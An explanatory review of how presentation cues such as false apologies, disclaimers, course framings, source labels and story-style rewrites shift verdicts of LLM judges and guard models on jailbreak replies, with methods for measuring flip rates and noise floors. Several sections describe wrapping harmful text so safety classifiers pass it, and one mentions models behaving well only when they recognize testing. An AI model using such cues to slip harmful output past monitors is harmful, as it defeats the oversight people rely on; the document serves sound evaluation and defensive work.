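# How presentation sways judgments of whether AI outputs and systems are safe

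## What presentation is, and why it can mislead a safety judgment

People and programs that judge whether an AI output or system is safe usually work from text, such as a chatbot's reply, a test log or a developer's report. The same content can be presented in many ways, and the presentation sometimes changes their verdict. This matters to anyone who relies on these verdicts, from a company choosing a content filter to a regulator reading a developer's account of its own tests.

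In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) describe a user who asks a chatbot for ten tweets asserting the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft secretly spray chemicals. The chatbot complies with a list that begins "The evidence is clear; chemtrails are real!" A second version puts one sentence before the same list: "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The added sentence sounds like a refusal, but it is false, because the chatbot then provides the same tweets. Most of the 11 language models tested on such pairs still tended to pick the version with the apology as safer.

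*Presentation* means the features of an output or document that can change without changing what it says or does, such as length, layout, tone and named source. *Substance* is what an output says or enables, or what a system does. Safety depends on substance. A *cue* is a single presentation feature that may sway a verdict, like the apology above.

### Who judges, and what they decide

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect preference data, which are records of the answers people liked better, and use them to train a reward model that can score any answer. They then train another model to produce answers that score highly. A quirk in the reward model's scores can become a pattern in the second model's answers, even though the reward model doesn't decide what a particular user may see.

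An *LLM judge* is a language model used to score, compare or classify outputs, usually because human rating is too slow or too expensive. A *guard model* classifies content as safe or unsafe, and companies often run one inside a product to block replies it classifies as unsafe. A *safety judge* is any automated system that labels outputs safe or unsafe, including guard models and LLM judges used for this purpose. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety judges also produce many of the published numbers on safety, including leaderboard scores, evaluations of defenses, and success rates for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training).

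Human raters, often crowdworkers, score or compare answers. Researchers train reward models on these ratings and check LLM judges against them, so a bias among raters can spread to both.

External reviewers, such as auditors or government testers, judge whole systems, and much of what they see is documents. One such document is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step of the argument if true. For example, the model may have behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested.

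### Kinds of cue

Presentation cues fall into three groups. *Form* covers length, layout and fluency. *Stance* is the attitude a text conveys toward its own content, through confidence, apology or disclaimers. *Source* is whoever appears to have written or endorsed the text, as indicated by an expert label, an affiliation or a certificate. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested a cue from each group on their chemtrail tweets: a wordier paraphrase, the apology, and a line crediting Wikipedia and academic research. In a safety report, the page count and charts are form, the assured or hesitant tone is stance, and the name of the laboratory that ran the tests is source.

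Some cues also add information, which makes it harder to claim that the substance stayed fixed. Zhou and colleagues, who added fixed sentences before or after replies and left the replies themselves unchanged, therefore separate two types. *Tone-only* cues add commentary without a new claim, such as a preface in which the model professes to have weighed the ethics of the request. *Claim-adding* cues also assert something that could be true or false, such as the apology in the chemtrail example or a preface announcing that the material is for an accredited university course. A critic can object that a judge who reads about a university course has learned something relevant, and sometimes that would be right, but the objection doesn't apply to tone-only cues. The distinction is a little blurry, since one disclaimer that Zhou and colleagues class as tone-only also calls the acts it introduces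 illegal, but it is good enough to separate the disputable results from the others. Most source cues add a claim, so it also matters whether the claim is true and whether the judge can check it.

A cue can lead a judge to pass something harmful, as the apology does, or to flag something harmless. Zhou and colleagues produced the second error by putting "Here is the information you asked for" in front of plain refusals. No information followed, yet a simple program that looks for stock refusal phrases flagged every refusal it had previously passed. Both errors need counting, because a judge can reduce either one by becoming stricter or more lenient overall. The *flip rate*, which includes both errors, is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when only the presentation changes. It means little unless it exceeds the *noise floor*, which is how often the judge changes its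 verdict when shown the same input again.

### How a useful cue fails

Judges have a reason to attend to apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant note that chatbots commonly apologize when they refuse an unsafe request. Apologies and safety therefore tend to appear together in the text that judges learn from, as do citations and safe answers about misinformation. A person who has read thousands of replies may pick up these patterns without noticing, and a model may pick them up in training.

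In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 replies, half are safe. Of the safe replies, 80% begin with an apology, compared with 5% of the unsafe ones. Later, the unsafe replies include an apology as often as the safe ones.

| | Safe replies | Unsafe replies | Share that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, at first | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| No apology, at first | 100 | 475 | 17% |
| Apology, later | 400 | 400 | 50% |
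| No apology, later | 100 | 100 | 50% |

At first, half the replies are safe, and the apology is 16 times as common among safe replies as among unsafe ones, so a reply that apologizes has a 94% chance of being safe. Later the apology is equally common in both, and the chance drops to 50%. A judge that learned from the first batch still treats an apology as a sign that a reply is 94% likely to be safe. It now passes 400 unsafe replies where it used to pass 25, although neither the judge nor the wording of the apology has changed. The replies could have shifted because an attacker told the model to apologize first, or because training rewarded the model for apologizing. Even if the apology stays as common in each group as it was at first, the chance falls to 64% in a test set where only one reply in ten is safe.

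The apology in this example is a *confound*, a feature that varies with the thing being judged and influences the verdict in its place. Confounds are hard to detect from accuracy alone. On the first batch, a judge that looked only at the apology would be right 875 times out of 1,000, which might well satisfy a developer who compared its verdicts with human labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant make this argument against the usual way of validating LLM judges. If 80% of the safe replies in a human-labeled dataset contain an apology, high agreement with the labels cannot show whether a judge has learned to recognize safety or apologies. Among their 11 models, those that agreed more closely with people were not reliably more resistant to cues.

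Something like the invented example has already happened in labor markets, with job performance in place of safety. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models came into wide use, applications tailored to the job posting predicted which workers would complete the job successfully. Employers valued this tailoring, and a one-standard-deviation increase in it improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Once the models were widely used, tailoring no longer predicted success. Economists have long held that a signal is informative when good candidates can produce it more easily than bad ones, and language models made tailoring easy for everybody.

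Unlike the judge in the invented example, these employers adjusted. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks on the same platform fell by 52% after an AI writing tool arrived in April 2023, and fell more among experienced employers. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell them from letters written with it. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. Employers had moved to a cue that is harder to fake, which may disadvantage newcomers who have no reputation yet.

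In science, the link between complex writing and quality even reversed when papers were AI-assisted. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the complexity of the writing in preprints with whether the work later passed peer review. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. Publication is a rough proxy for merit and the detection of AI assistance is imperfect, but the pattern appeared in three preprint archives and again in reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference.

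### When presentation is real evidence

Relying on presentation can still be rational. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend the best-known habit of this kind, believing statements that are easy to take in. Repetition, rhyme and even sharper print all make people more likely to judge a statement true. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to show that the habit beats guessing as long as most of the statements a person encounters are true. The gain can be small. If 90% of easily processed statements are true and people accept 60% of them, they are right 58% of the time. The gain also depends on most statements being true, which may hold for someone reading an encyclopedia but which someone grading replies to jailbreaks can't assume. People can also unlearn the habit. In an experiment by Unkelbach that the article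 describes, participants who had first seen a series of easy-to-read falsehoods later judged harder-to-read statements as more likely to be true.

Source cues have a stronger defense. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts whose technical claims the layperson cannot check. It helps to know the experts' credentials, who pays them, and whether one can answer the other's objections while the other cannot. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only a specialist can assess today often become easy to check later. For example, few people can work out whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it does. A reviewer can likewise assess a developer's track record by checking its earlier safety claims against what happened in real use.

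Two of Goldman's warnings apply directly here. Quick, smooth answers can make a skilled debater or a well-coached witness look better informed, but they are not a true sign of expertise. A second expert who agrees with the first adds weight only if that agreement was more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A follower who would have agreed either way adds nothing, and neither does a second certificate that rests on the first one's tests.

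Clear writing and checkable citations are useful for a different reason. They help a judge assess the substance, because errors are easier to find in a clear argument and a citation tells the judge where to look. But a citation only helps if the judge checks it. The invented reference that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attached to their chemtrail tweets looks real until someone tries to look it up.

Counting polish against a text would be just as mistaken as counting it in the text's favor. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health-informatics articles, found patterns suggesting that AI assistance is not simply a marker of poorer scholarship, and recommends judging manuscripts by their quality and accountability. Similarly, a judge that penalized every apology would penalize honest refusals.

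### The test, and what it applies to

A cue is influencing a judge of any kind if changing the cue, but not the substance, would change the verdict. Judges that can see the whole output have the least reason to be influenced this way. An apology, for example, is at best indirect evidence about the text that follows it, and a judge that can read that text doesn't need indirect evidence. But external reviewers often cannot inspect the system itself, so a track record or an independent test may be the best evidence they have, and they can reasonably give some weight to the source.

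A program that labels everything safe would pass this test perfectly, so passing it is not enough to make a good judge. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of LLM judges that score scientific ideas, therefore measures separately how stable the scores are when only the style changes and whether they rise or fall as the scientific content gets better or worse. It also includes a harder check that pairs a strong idea in plain words with a weak one written persuasively. The equivalent for safety would pair a plainly worded harmless reply with a polished harmful one.

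A safe output also differs from a safe system. An output's safety depends on what one piece of text says or enables, while a system's safety depends on what it does in all the situations it will meet, including attacks, and with any tools it can operate. A thousand harmless replies do not show how a model will behave under the next jailbreak, and a filter may block the harmful text that a model sometimes writes. Zhou and colleagues tested judges only on single replies, so their results do not establish how well anyone judges an agent's long sequence of actions, let alone a safety case.

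Safety also differs from quality, since instructions for a poison could be accurate, well organized and dangerous. Much of the research on presentation measures which answers people prefer, and those preferences may carry almost no information about harm. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark model outputs for ten types of error, including harmfulness, and another group rate overall quality. The tasks were ordinary, such as summarizing news and describing products, and fewer than 1% of the outputs were harmful. Harmfulness made no measurable contribution to the quality ratings.

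Their explanation is that raters lean on surface features because fluency takes less effort to check than facts. This could well apply to safety too, but it needs to be measured separately, because biases found in judgments of quality may not carry over to judgments of safety. For example, earlier studies of answer quality had reported that LLM judges favor longer answers, but when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened replies without changing their meaning and asked which model was safer, the models' win rates moved by less than 2.5 percentage points.

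## Testing whether a judge responds to presentation

A tester can check whether a particular cue affects a particular judge's labels by having the judge label a set of replies, changing only the cue, and having the judge label them again. The steps below suit a safety judge that labels single replies as safe or unsafe, and mostly follow the method of Zhou and colleagues.

1. Collect harmful and harmless replies whose labels people have checked.
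2. Have the judge label each reply several times unchanged, with the same model, instructions and settings as in normal use. The rate at which its verdicts differ is the noise floor.
3. Add or change one cue, and confirm that the rest of the reply is identical.
4. Have the judge label the altered replies, also several times.
5. Take the replies that the judge first labeled correctly and calculate the share that it now labels wrongly. This is the flip rate.
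6. Count how many verdicts moved from unsafe to safe and how many moved the other way, and test whether the difference could be chance.
7. If the experiment covers several cues, correct for the number of tests.
8. Ask people who don't know which verdicts changed to confirm that the substance is the same.

The harmless replies catch false alarms. The tester should also change the substance of some replies, to expose a judge that gives everything the same label. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from the RAND Corporation that includes such a check. The software alters layout, wording and length, and it also rewrites replies so that the correct label reverses while the topic and structure stay the same. A good judge should reverse its verdict on these rewritten replies.

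### A worked example

Suppose a judge labels 180 of 200 harmful replies "unsafe". A tester then puts a disclaimer in front of every reply, and the judge switches 27 of the 180 to "safe" and 3 of the 20 it had missed to "unsafe".

| | Unsafe with disclaimer | Safe with disclaimer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at first | 153 | 27 | 180 |
| Safe at first | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

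The flip rate is 27 out of 180, or 15%. The share of replies labeled unsafe falls from 90% to 78%. If these were a chatbot's replies to jailbreaks, its developer could report that the attack success rate fell by 12 percentage points, even though the chatbot had produced the same harmful text.

The exact McNemar test shows whether the disclaimer pushes verdicts in one direction. It leaves out the 170 replies whose verdicts stayed the same and uses only the 30 that changed. If the disclaimer had no effect, each of those 30 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 30 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 27 to 3:

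p = 2 × (1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060) / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.000008

The four numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two or three heads in 30 tosses, and doubling their sum includes the ways to get three or fewer tails. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 119,000 experiments.

The coin toss is a reasonable model of a judge's random changes because they tend to balance. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison unchanged. Of the 105 outcomes that changed, 56 moved toward one model and 49 toward the other.

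A tester needs both the flip rate and the McNemar test because each can miss an effect that the other detects. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a preface about ethical reflection changed 14 of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" and moved 5 verdicts the other way. The McNemar test gives p = 0.064, which is weak evidence that the preface favors one verdict. But GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on those replies had been consistent without the preface, so the preface probably made them less consistent. The flip rate can also be zero when a cue matters. When harmful replies ended with a moralizing sentence, Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, caught 16 that it had missed and lost none. The flip rate omits those 16 because it counts only verdicts that were correct at first.

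Testing many cues makes a false alarm more likely. If nine independent cues have no effect and each is tested at a 5% threshold, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant. Zhou and colleagues used Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values and holds the smallest to a threshold of 5% divided by nine, the next to 5% divided by eight, and so on until one fails. The p-value in the worked example would pass easily. But if the strongest of nine cues produced eight flips to "safe" and none the other way, it would fail, because its p-value of 0.008 is above the threshold of 0.0056. Nine flips would pass, which is 5% of 180 correct verdicts, so an experiment of this size could easily miss smaller effects.

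Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reached similar figures when planning their experiment. They calculated that 300 items gave a better than 85% chance of detecting an effect of 5 percentage points, and 200 items gave an 80% chance of detecting one of 7 points. Dev and colleagues tried out their software on only 10 to 16 items per benchmark, so one item can shift a score by 6 to 10 points.

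### Measuring the noise floor

Most judges give somewhat inconsistent verdicts even when developers fix the model version and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their safety comparisons at temperature zero, the 11 models changed between 0% and 5.7% of their votes. This happens partly because servers process requests in batches and may use slightly different calculations for different batches. These tiny numerical differences change a vote only when the judge is almost undecided, so a changed vote may mean that the two replies are about equally safe.

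The floor varies too much for a tester to rely on a figure from a published study. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the models compared answer quality at temperature zero, and recommends at least five reruns. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports about 14% for two judges at a temperature of 1. Yorke's judge changed 21.2% of its outcomes under the benchmark's default instructions, but only 2% to 7% when it gave verdicts without reasoning first. Yorke counted moves into and out of ties, so a verdict had more ways to change than a safe or unsafe label does. Still, the same model's floor differed by as much as tenfold depending on its instructions, so the tester has to measure the floor for the exact setup that will be used.

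Weng and colleagues reworded the written policy that a safety judge applies, keeping its meaning and the records of AI agents' actions the same. To isolate the effect of the rewording, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on identical reruns from the share that changed after the rewording. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts after the rewording and 6.8% on identical reruns, so the rewording accounts for about 1 percentage point. Gemini 3 Flash changed about 9% after the rewording but only 1.1% on reruns, so the rewording accounts for almost 8 points. Without the subtraction, the two judges would look equally unreliable. The same calculation works when the presentation of the records changes instead of the policy.

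Published floors are not always comparable, even for the same kind of verdict. Zhou and colleagues report the share of replies whose three verdicts were not all the same, while Weng and colleagues report the share of pairs of verdicts that differed. When three verdicts split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so on the same data the pairwise figure would be two thirds of the per-reply figure. The pairwise figure is fairer to compare with a flip rate based on single verdicts, because that rate also comes from comparing two verdicts at a time.

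The altered replies need reruns too, because a cue can make a judge less consistent. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 0.5% of Zhou and colleagues' original replies but on 10% of those that opened with a false refusal. Taking the majority of three verdicts removes much of this inconsistency and keeps the flips that persist across reruns. Testers should also decide in advance how to handle answers they can't read. Gemini 3 Flash often returned malformed output in Weng and colleagues' experiment, and counting those cases as changed verdicts raises its corrected figure from 7.6% to 26.6%.

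### Choosing and labeling the replies

If a label is wrong, the tester will count a correct verdict as the judge's error. Zhou and colleagues took their labels from an existing benchmark, where a classifier had assigned them, and then had people check 100 of the flips. In 90 cases the judge had made an error. The other 10 were replies labeled as refusals that contained usable harmful content, so the cue had changed the judge's verdict from wrong to right. The check was limited because one of the two annotators was an author and the other saw only 40 of the 145 items in the full sample.

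Testers should include difficult cases but count them separately. Weng and colleagues used a dataset in which every item has a strict and a lenient human label, and treated an item as ambiguous if the two labels differed. Only about 10% were ambiguous, so they oversampled these to get 150 clear cases and 150 ambiguous ones. A changed verdict may be reasonable on an ambiguous case, but it is a failure on a clear one. Testing only clear cases would probably make a judge look steadier than it is in use. In Yorke's unchanged reruns, the outcome changed on 43% of the prompts where the judge had called a tie, compared with about 5% of those where it had a strong preference.

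### Changing a cue without changing the substance

The safest method, used by Zhou and colleagues, is to add a fixed piece of text around a reply, because a program can confirm that every character of the original is still there. This method can't test the effects of fluency, layout or a tone that runs through the whole reply. The added text may also combine several cues. Zhou and colleagues' false refusal also introduces the harmful content as purely hypothetical, so they can't tell which part influenced the judges. Any addition makes the reply longer too, which a tester could control for by adding a neutral sentence of the same length to another copy.

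To test how the style of a whole reply affects a judge, researchers usually have a language model rewrite the reply. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. Annotators who had not seen the original labels then labeled the rewritten replies, and their labels matched the originals 99% to 100% of the time. This is good evidence that harmful replies stayed harmful, although a yes-or-no label can't show whether a story left out a step and became less useful to a criminal. The researchers also ran each judge only once, at temperature zero. Many of the changes they report are only one or two replies out of 50 and could be noise, but one judge missed 12 more harmful replies in the story style, and it was almost certainly responding to something in the rewriting.

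A rewriting model can be especially unreliable with harmful text because of its own safety training. Dev and colleagues used GPT-4o to edit records of AI agents at work, making some break the rules of a safety benchmark and others comply. A human reviewer had to correct 14 of the 16 records edited to break the rules, mainly because of GPT-4o's safeguards, but only 2 of the 16 edited to comply. The choice of rewriter can also favor one of the judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened replies with Command R, one of the models they were testing, and they caution that a model may prefer its own wording.

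Even a careful rewriter makes changes that nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they begin with a vowel, which it presumably should not. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

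Their method, RATE, has the model rewrite the review a second time so that it begins with "It" again. The typos stay fixed and the score stays at −5.6. RATE compares the first rewrite with the second, so both versions have been through the rewriting model and have clean spelling. Their scores are the same, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is zero. For a dataset, RATE averages these differences over all the texts.

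Reber and colleagues checked RATE in two cases where the effect should be close to zero. As they added more typos to reviews that began with a vowel, RATE's estimate of the vowel's effect stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero. They then measured how length affected a classifier that was supposed to detect only whether a review was positive. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero, even when they selected the data so that longer reviews were more often positive.

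The RATE paper proves that the method works on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unrequested changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the cue, and their effect on the score must be the same with or without the cue. Either assumption could fail for a safety judge. A rewriter told to add an apology to instructions for a crime might also make them vaguer, while one told to remove an apology would leave them as they were. For a reply that originally had an apology, RATE would then compare clear instructions without an apology to vaguer ones with it, and would attribute the effect of the vagueness to the apology. The second assumption fits a reward model's score better than a safe or unsafe verdict, because fixing a typo may change such a verdict only when the judge is close to undecided.

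Some changes, such as excessive agreement with the user or vaguer wording, may make an answer worse, so the right verdict is not obvious. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to build pairs of answers. For each feature, people chose the answer they preferred in 100 pairs, with three judgments per pair, so that a model's preferences could be compared with theirs. The comparison mattered for bulleted and numbered lists, which reward models strongly preferred, because people mostly preferred them too. The study measured answer quality, and its human baseline can't reveal a bias that people and models share.

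### Testing judges that compare two replies

Many LLM judges choose the better of two replies, which allows other designs. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's *tie detection* test, the judge is asked which is safer, a reply or a copy of that reply with a cue added. The right answer is a tie. They subtract the original's percentage of wins from the altered copy's, so 100 means the judge always chose the version with the cue and −100 means it always chose the original. A score of zero doesn't prove that the judge recognized the ties, because it could also have chosen each version half the time.

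Their *win-rate shift* test is closer to ordinary use. The judge compares replies from two models, and the researchers measure how much one model's win rate changes when they add the cue to all its replies. The two tests can give very different results. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, an apology scored 97 in tie detection but changed win rates by only 15 percentage points. A slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison between texts that differ only in an apology, but when the replies also differ in other ways, it can decide only the close comparisons. For some judges, the order of the replies had the opposite pattern, mattering little when the texts were nearly identical and much more when they differed.

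The win-rate shift also depends on how closely matched the models are, and it can hide changes that cancel out. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the overall score moved by only half a point, but 27% of the outcomes changed, about 7 percentage points more than reruns alone would explain. This could be acceptable for ranking two models, but it would be a serious problem for someone using the individual verdicts to decide which replies a person should review.

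A *label-swap* test checks whether a judge responds to cues about an answer's source. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed judges two answers with a statement about each one's origin, such as that a human expert had written it, and then swapped the statements. Each answer appears once with each label, so a real difference in quality cannot explain a preference for the label. Telling whether "expert" helped one answer or "unknown source" hurt the other would require a version without labels. The test also can't detect a judge that always picks the first answer.

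Marioriyad and colleagues define their main measure as the share of verdicts that change after the swap, but their tables give the difference in how often the judge picked the first answer. Suppose that in 100 pairs, 15 choices follow the "expert" label when it moves and 10 go against it. 25 verdicts have changed, but the difference is only 5 points. Subtracting one count from the other removes some random noise, but it also hides any real effects that run in opposite directions. Reporting both counts, as the McNemar test requires, avoids the problem.

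### Why accuracy and stated reasons are not enough

In the worked example, a developer who checked the judge against human labels before adding the disclaimer would have found that it caught 90% of harmful replies. That check would not have revealed the 27 flips, even with more labeled replies of the same kind, because a judge can agree with people by relying on a confound. In the paired test, the judge sees every reply in both forms, so the cue appears equally often among safe and unsafe replies and the judge cannot use it to tell them apart.

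Asking a judge to explain itself can't replace changing the cue and checking whether the verdict changes. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for a short reason with every choice, and most of their judges rarely or never mentioned the labels, even when swapping them changed the outcome. The required format put the choice first, so the judge wrote its reason after committing to an answer. Mentioning a cue also doesn't prove that it influenced the choice. One model referred to the supposed author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, but swapping the labels produced a net shift of only 3 points. Dev and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of their experiments because its written reasoning was often inconsistent with the score it gave. A stated reason can still suggest which cue to test next.

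## How disclaimers, refusals and formatting move automated safety judges

Many automated safety judges give nearly all the same verdicts after a tester adds a disclaimer or a refusal to a reply. Others change their verdicts often enough to distort a published result, and a cue that misleads one judge may not affect another. The evidence comes from judgments of safety or of whether a reply complied with a harmful request, not of answer quality.

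### Sentences added to a reply

In a September 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues tested eight judges on 600 replies to jailbreaks, half harmful and half refusals. The replies came from four older chatbots, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. Five judges were general chat models with written grading instructions, and GPT-4o-mini counted as two of these because it was used with two different sets of instructions. Two more were guard models, and the last was a simple program that searches for refusal phrases.

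Six of the nine additions make a harmful reply sound safer, and the other three make a refusal sound dangerous. The table gives flip rates, in percent, for three of the additions to harmful replies: the false refusal (which also calls the harmful text hypothetical), the university-course framing, and the tone-only preface about ethics.

| Judge | False refusal | Course framing | Ethical preface | Noise floor |
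|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary instructions | 19.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The false refusal changed 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts, and the course framing changed 34 of Llama Guard 4's 277. After subtracting the few verdicts that moved the other way, these additions would lower a chatbot's measured attack success rate by about 19 percentage points if GPT-4o-mini graded the replies, and by 11 if Llama Guard 4 did.

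OpenAI's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, changed at most 1.2% of its correct verdicts under any of the nine additions, which is below its noise floor. DeepSeek-Chat's noise floor is higher than all its flip rates, so the experiment can't show whether the additions influenced it. The additions to refusals had little effect on any of the language models, with flip rates of at most 2.3%.

As a group, additions that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, while additions that made a claim flipped 6.2% and 5.3%. Most of the effect therefore comes from additions that a critic could call new information. That objection is weak for the false refusal, because the judge can see the harmful text that follows it.

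Some additions made judges stricter. When harmful replies began with a disclaimer, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 10 that it had missed without one, and it still flagged all the replies it had caught before. A disclaimer that calls the following text illegal and unethical may alert a judge to the harm.

Smaller judges can be much less stable. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested three small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on replies that people had labeled. Adding one sentence of refusal before the harmful text flipped 39%, 83% and 88% of their correct "unsafe" verdicts. The two highest figures come from only 47 and 16 replies, because those two judges had already missed more than 80% of the harmful replies. Gao did not tune the grading instructions, which may explain some of the misses. Still, the result suggests that a refusal can mislead some judges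 even without the hypothetical framing that Zhou and colleagues combined with it.

Gao also tested the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model trained to recognize harmful replies. The refusal flipped only 0.4% of its correct verdicts. Two human annotators checked 80 of the replies whose verdicts had flipped, and in two cases one of them missed the harm because of the refusal.

### Choosing the safer of two replies

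A judge that would label two replies correctly if it saw each one alone can still favor one because of a cue when it compares them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,303 pairs of replies about child sexual abuse, sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. They varied five cues: an opening apology, a fake source, a closing offer of more help, a wordier paraphrase, and the order of the two replies.

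Apologies had by far the largest effect when a judge compared a reply with an altered copy of that reply. Nine of the 11 judges favored the copy with the apology, by margins of 39 to 97 points. Command R Plus showed almost no preference, and the smaller Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points.

When the judges compared replies from two different models, adding an apology to all of one model's replies raised its win rate by only 4 to 15 percentage points with eight judges and by about 1 point with two. With Command R as the judge, it lowered the win rate by 8 points. The order of the replies could matter even more in this test, as Claude 3 Haiku favored the second reply by up to 29 points. Users can largely cancel this preference by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they tested the other cues.

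The fake source never raised a model's win rate, and with seven judges it lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant do not settle on a reason. A small penalty may be correct, since an invented citation can make misinformation more convincing. The closing offer of help shifted win rates by no more than 2 points, and added length had a similarly small effect. Earlier studies may have found a preference for longer answers because those answers could also contain more information.

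### Rewriting the whole reply

Cues that run through an entire reply can mislead a safety judge even when an added sentence does not. When Eiras and colleagues had replies rewritten in other styles, human labels hardly changed, but three of the four safety judges they tested missed harmful replies more often when those replies read like stories.

| Judge | Harmful replies missed: original | Harmful replies missed: story | Harmless replies flagged: original | Harmless replies flagged: story |
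|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The three judges that missed more harm also raised fewer false alarms, so the story style made them more lenient overall, while it made Llama Guard 3 slightly stricter. Bullet points improved every judge's accuracy, but only by one or two replies in 100, which could be noise.

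Results for the HarmBench classifier show why testers should not rely on added sentences alone. Gao left harmful replies unaltered but introduced them as dialogue from a novel, which flipped 1.5% of the classifier's correct verdicts. When Eiras and colleagues had harmful replies rewritten as stories, the classifier's rate of missed harm tripled. The two studies used different replies, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

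Much smaller rewordings can also change a judge's verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, describe a guard model that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. They tested six guard models on replies and several paraphrases of each. When a model labeled the original unsafe with high confidence, at least one paraphrase changed the label in 36% to 75% of cases, compared with less than 1% when it labeled the original safe with high confidence.

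These percentages can't be compared with flip rates for a single cue, because every extra paraphrase gives the label another chance to change. Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning, even though they had passed a check by a small language model. One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorized people in.

### Why the results differ

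GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 judged the same replies but were vulnerable to different additions, so the replies can't explain the difference. The two judges presumably learned different associations from their training data. The grading instructions also matter, as the two GPT-4o-mini rows in the first table show.

The subject of the reply also matters. The false refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 13 of 28 replies containing disinformation and 15 of 34 containing sexual content, but on none of the 17 about malware. The course framing changed Llama Guard 4's verdict on 14 of 40 replies about privacy and none of 15 about malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends in better with prose than with code. Alternatively, harmful code may be easier to recognize, so a cue has less influence on the verdict. The groups are too small to show which explanation is right.

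Reasoning before answering may help judges resist these additions. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b could write up to 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before its verdict, while the other language models had at most 20, enough for little more than the verdict. But Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the additions to harmful replies even with the 20-token limit, so reasoning isn't always necessary.

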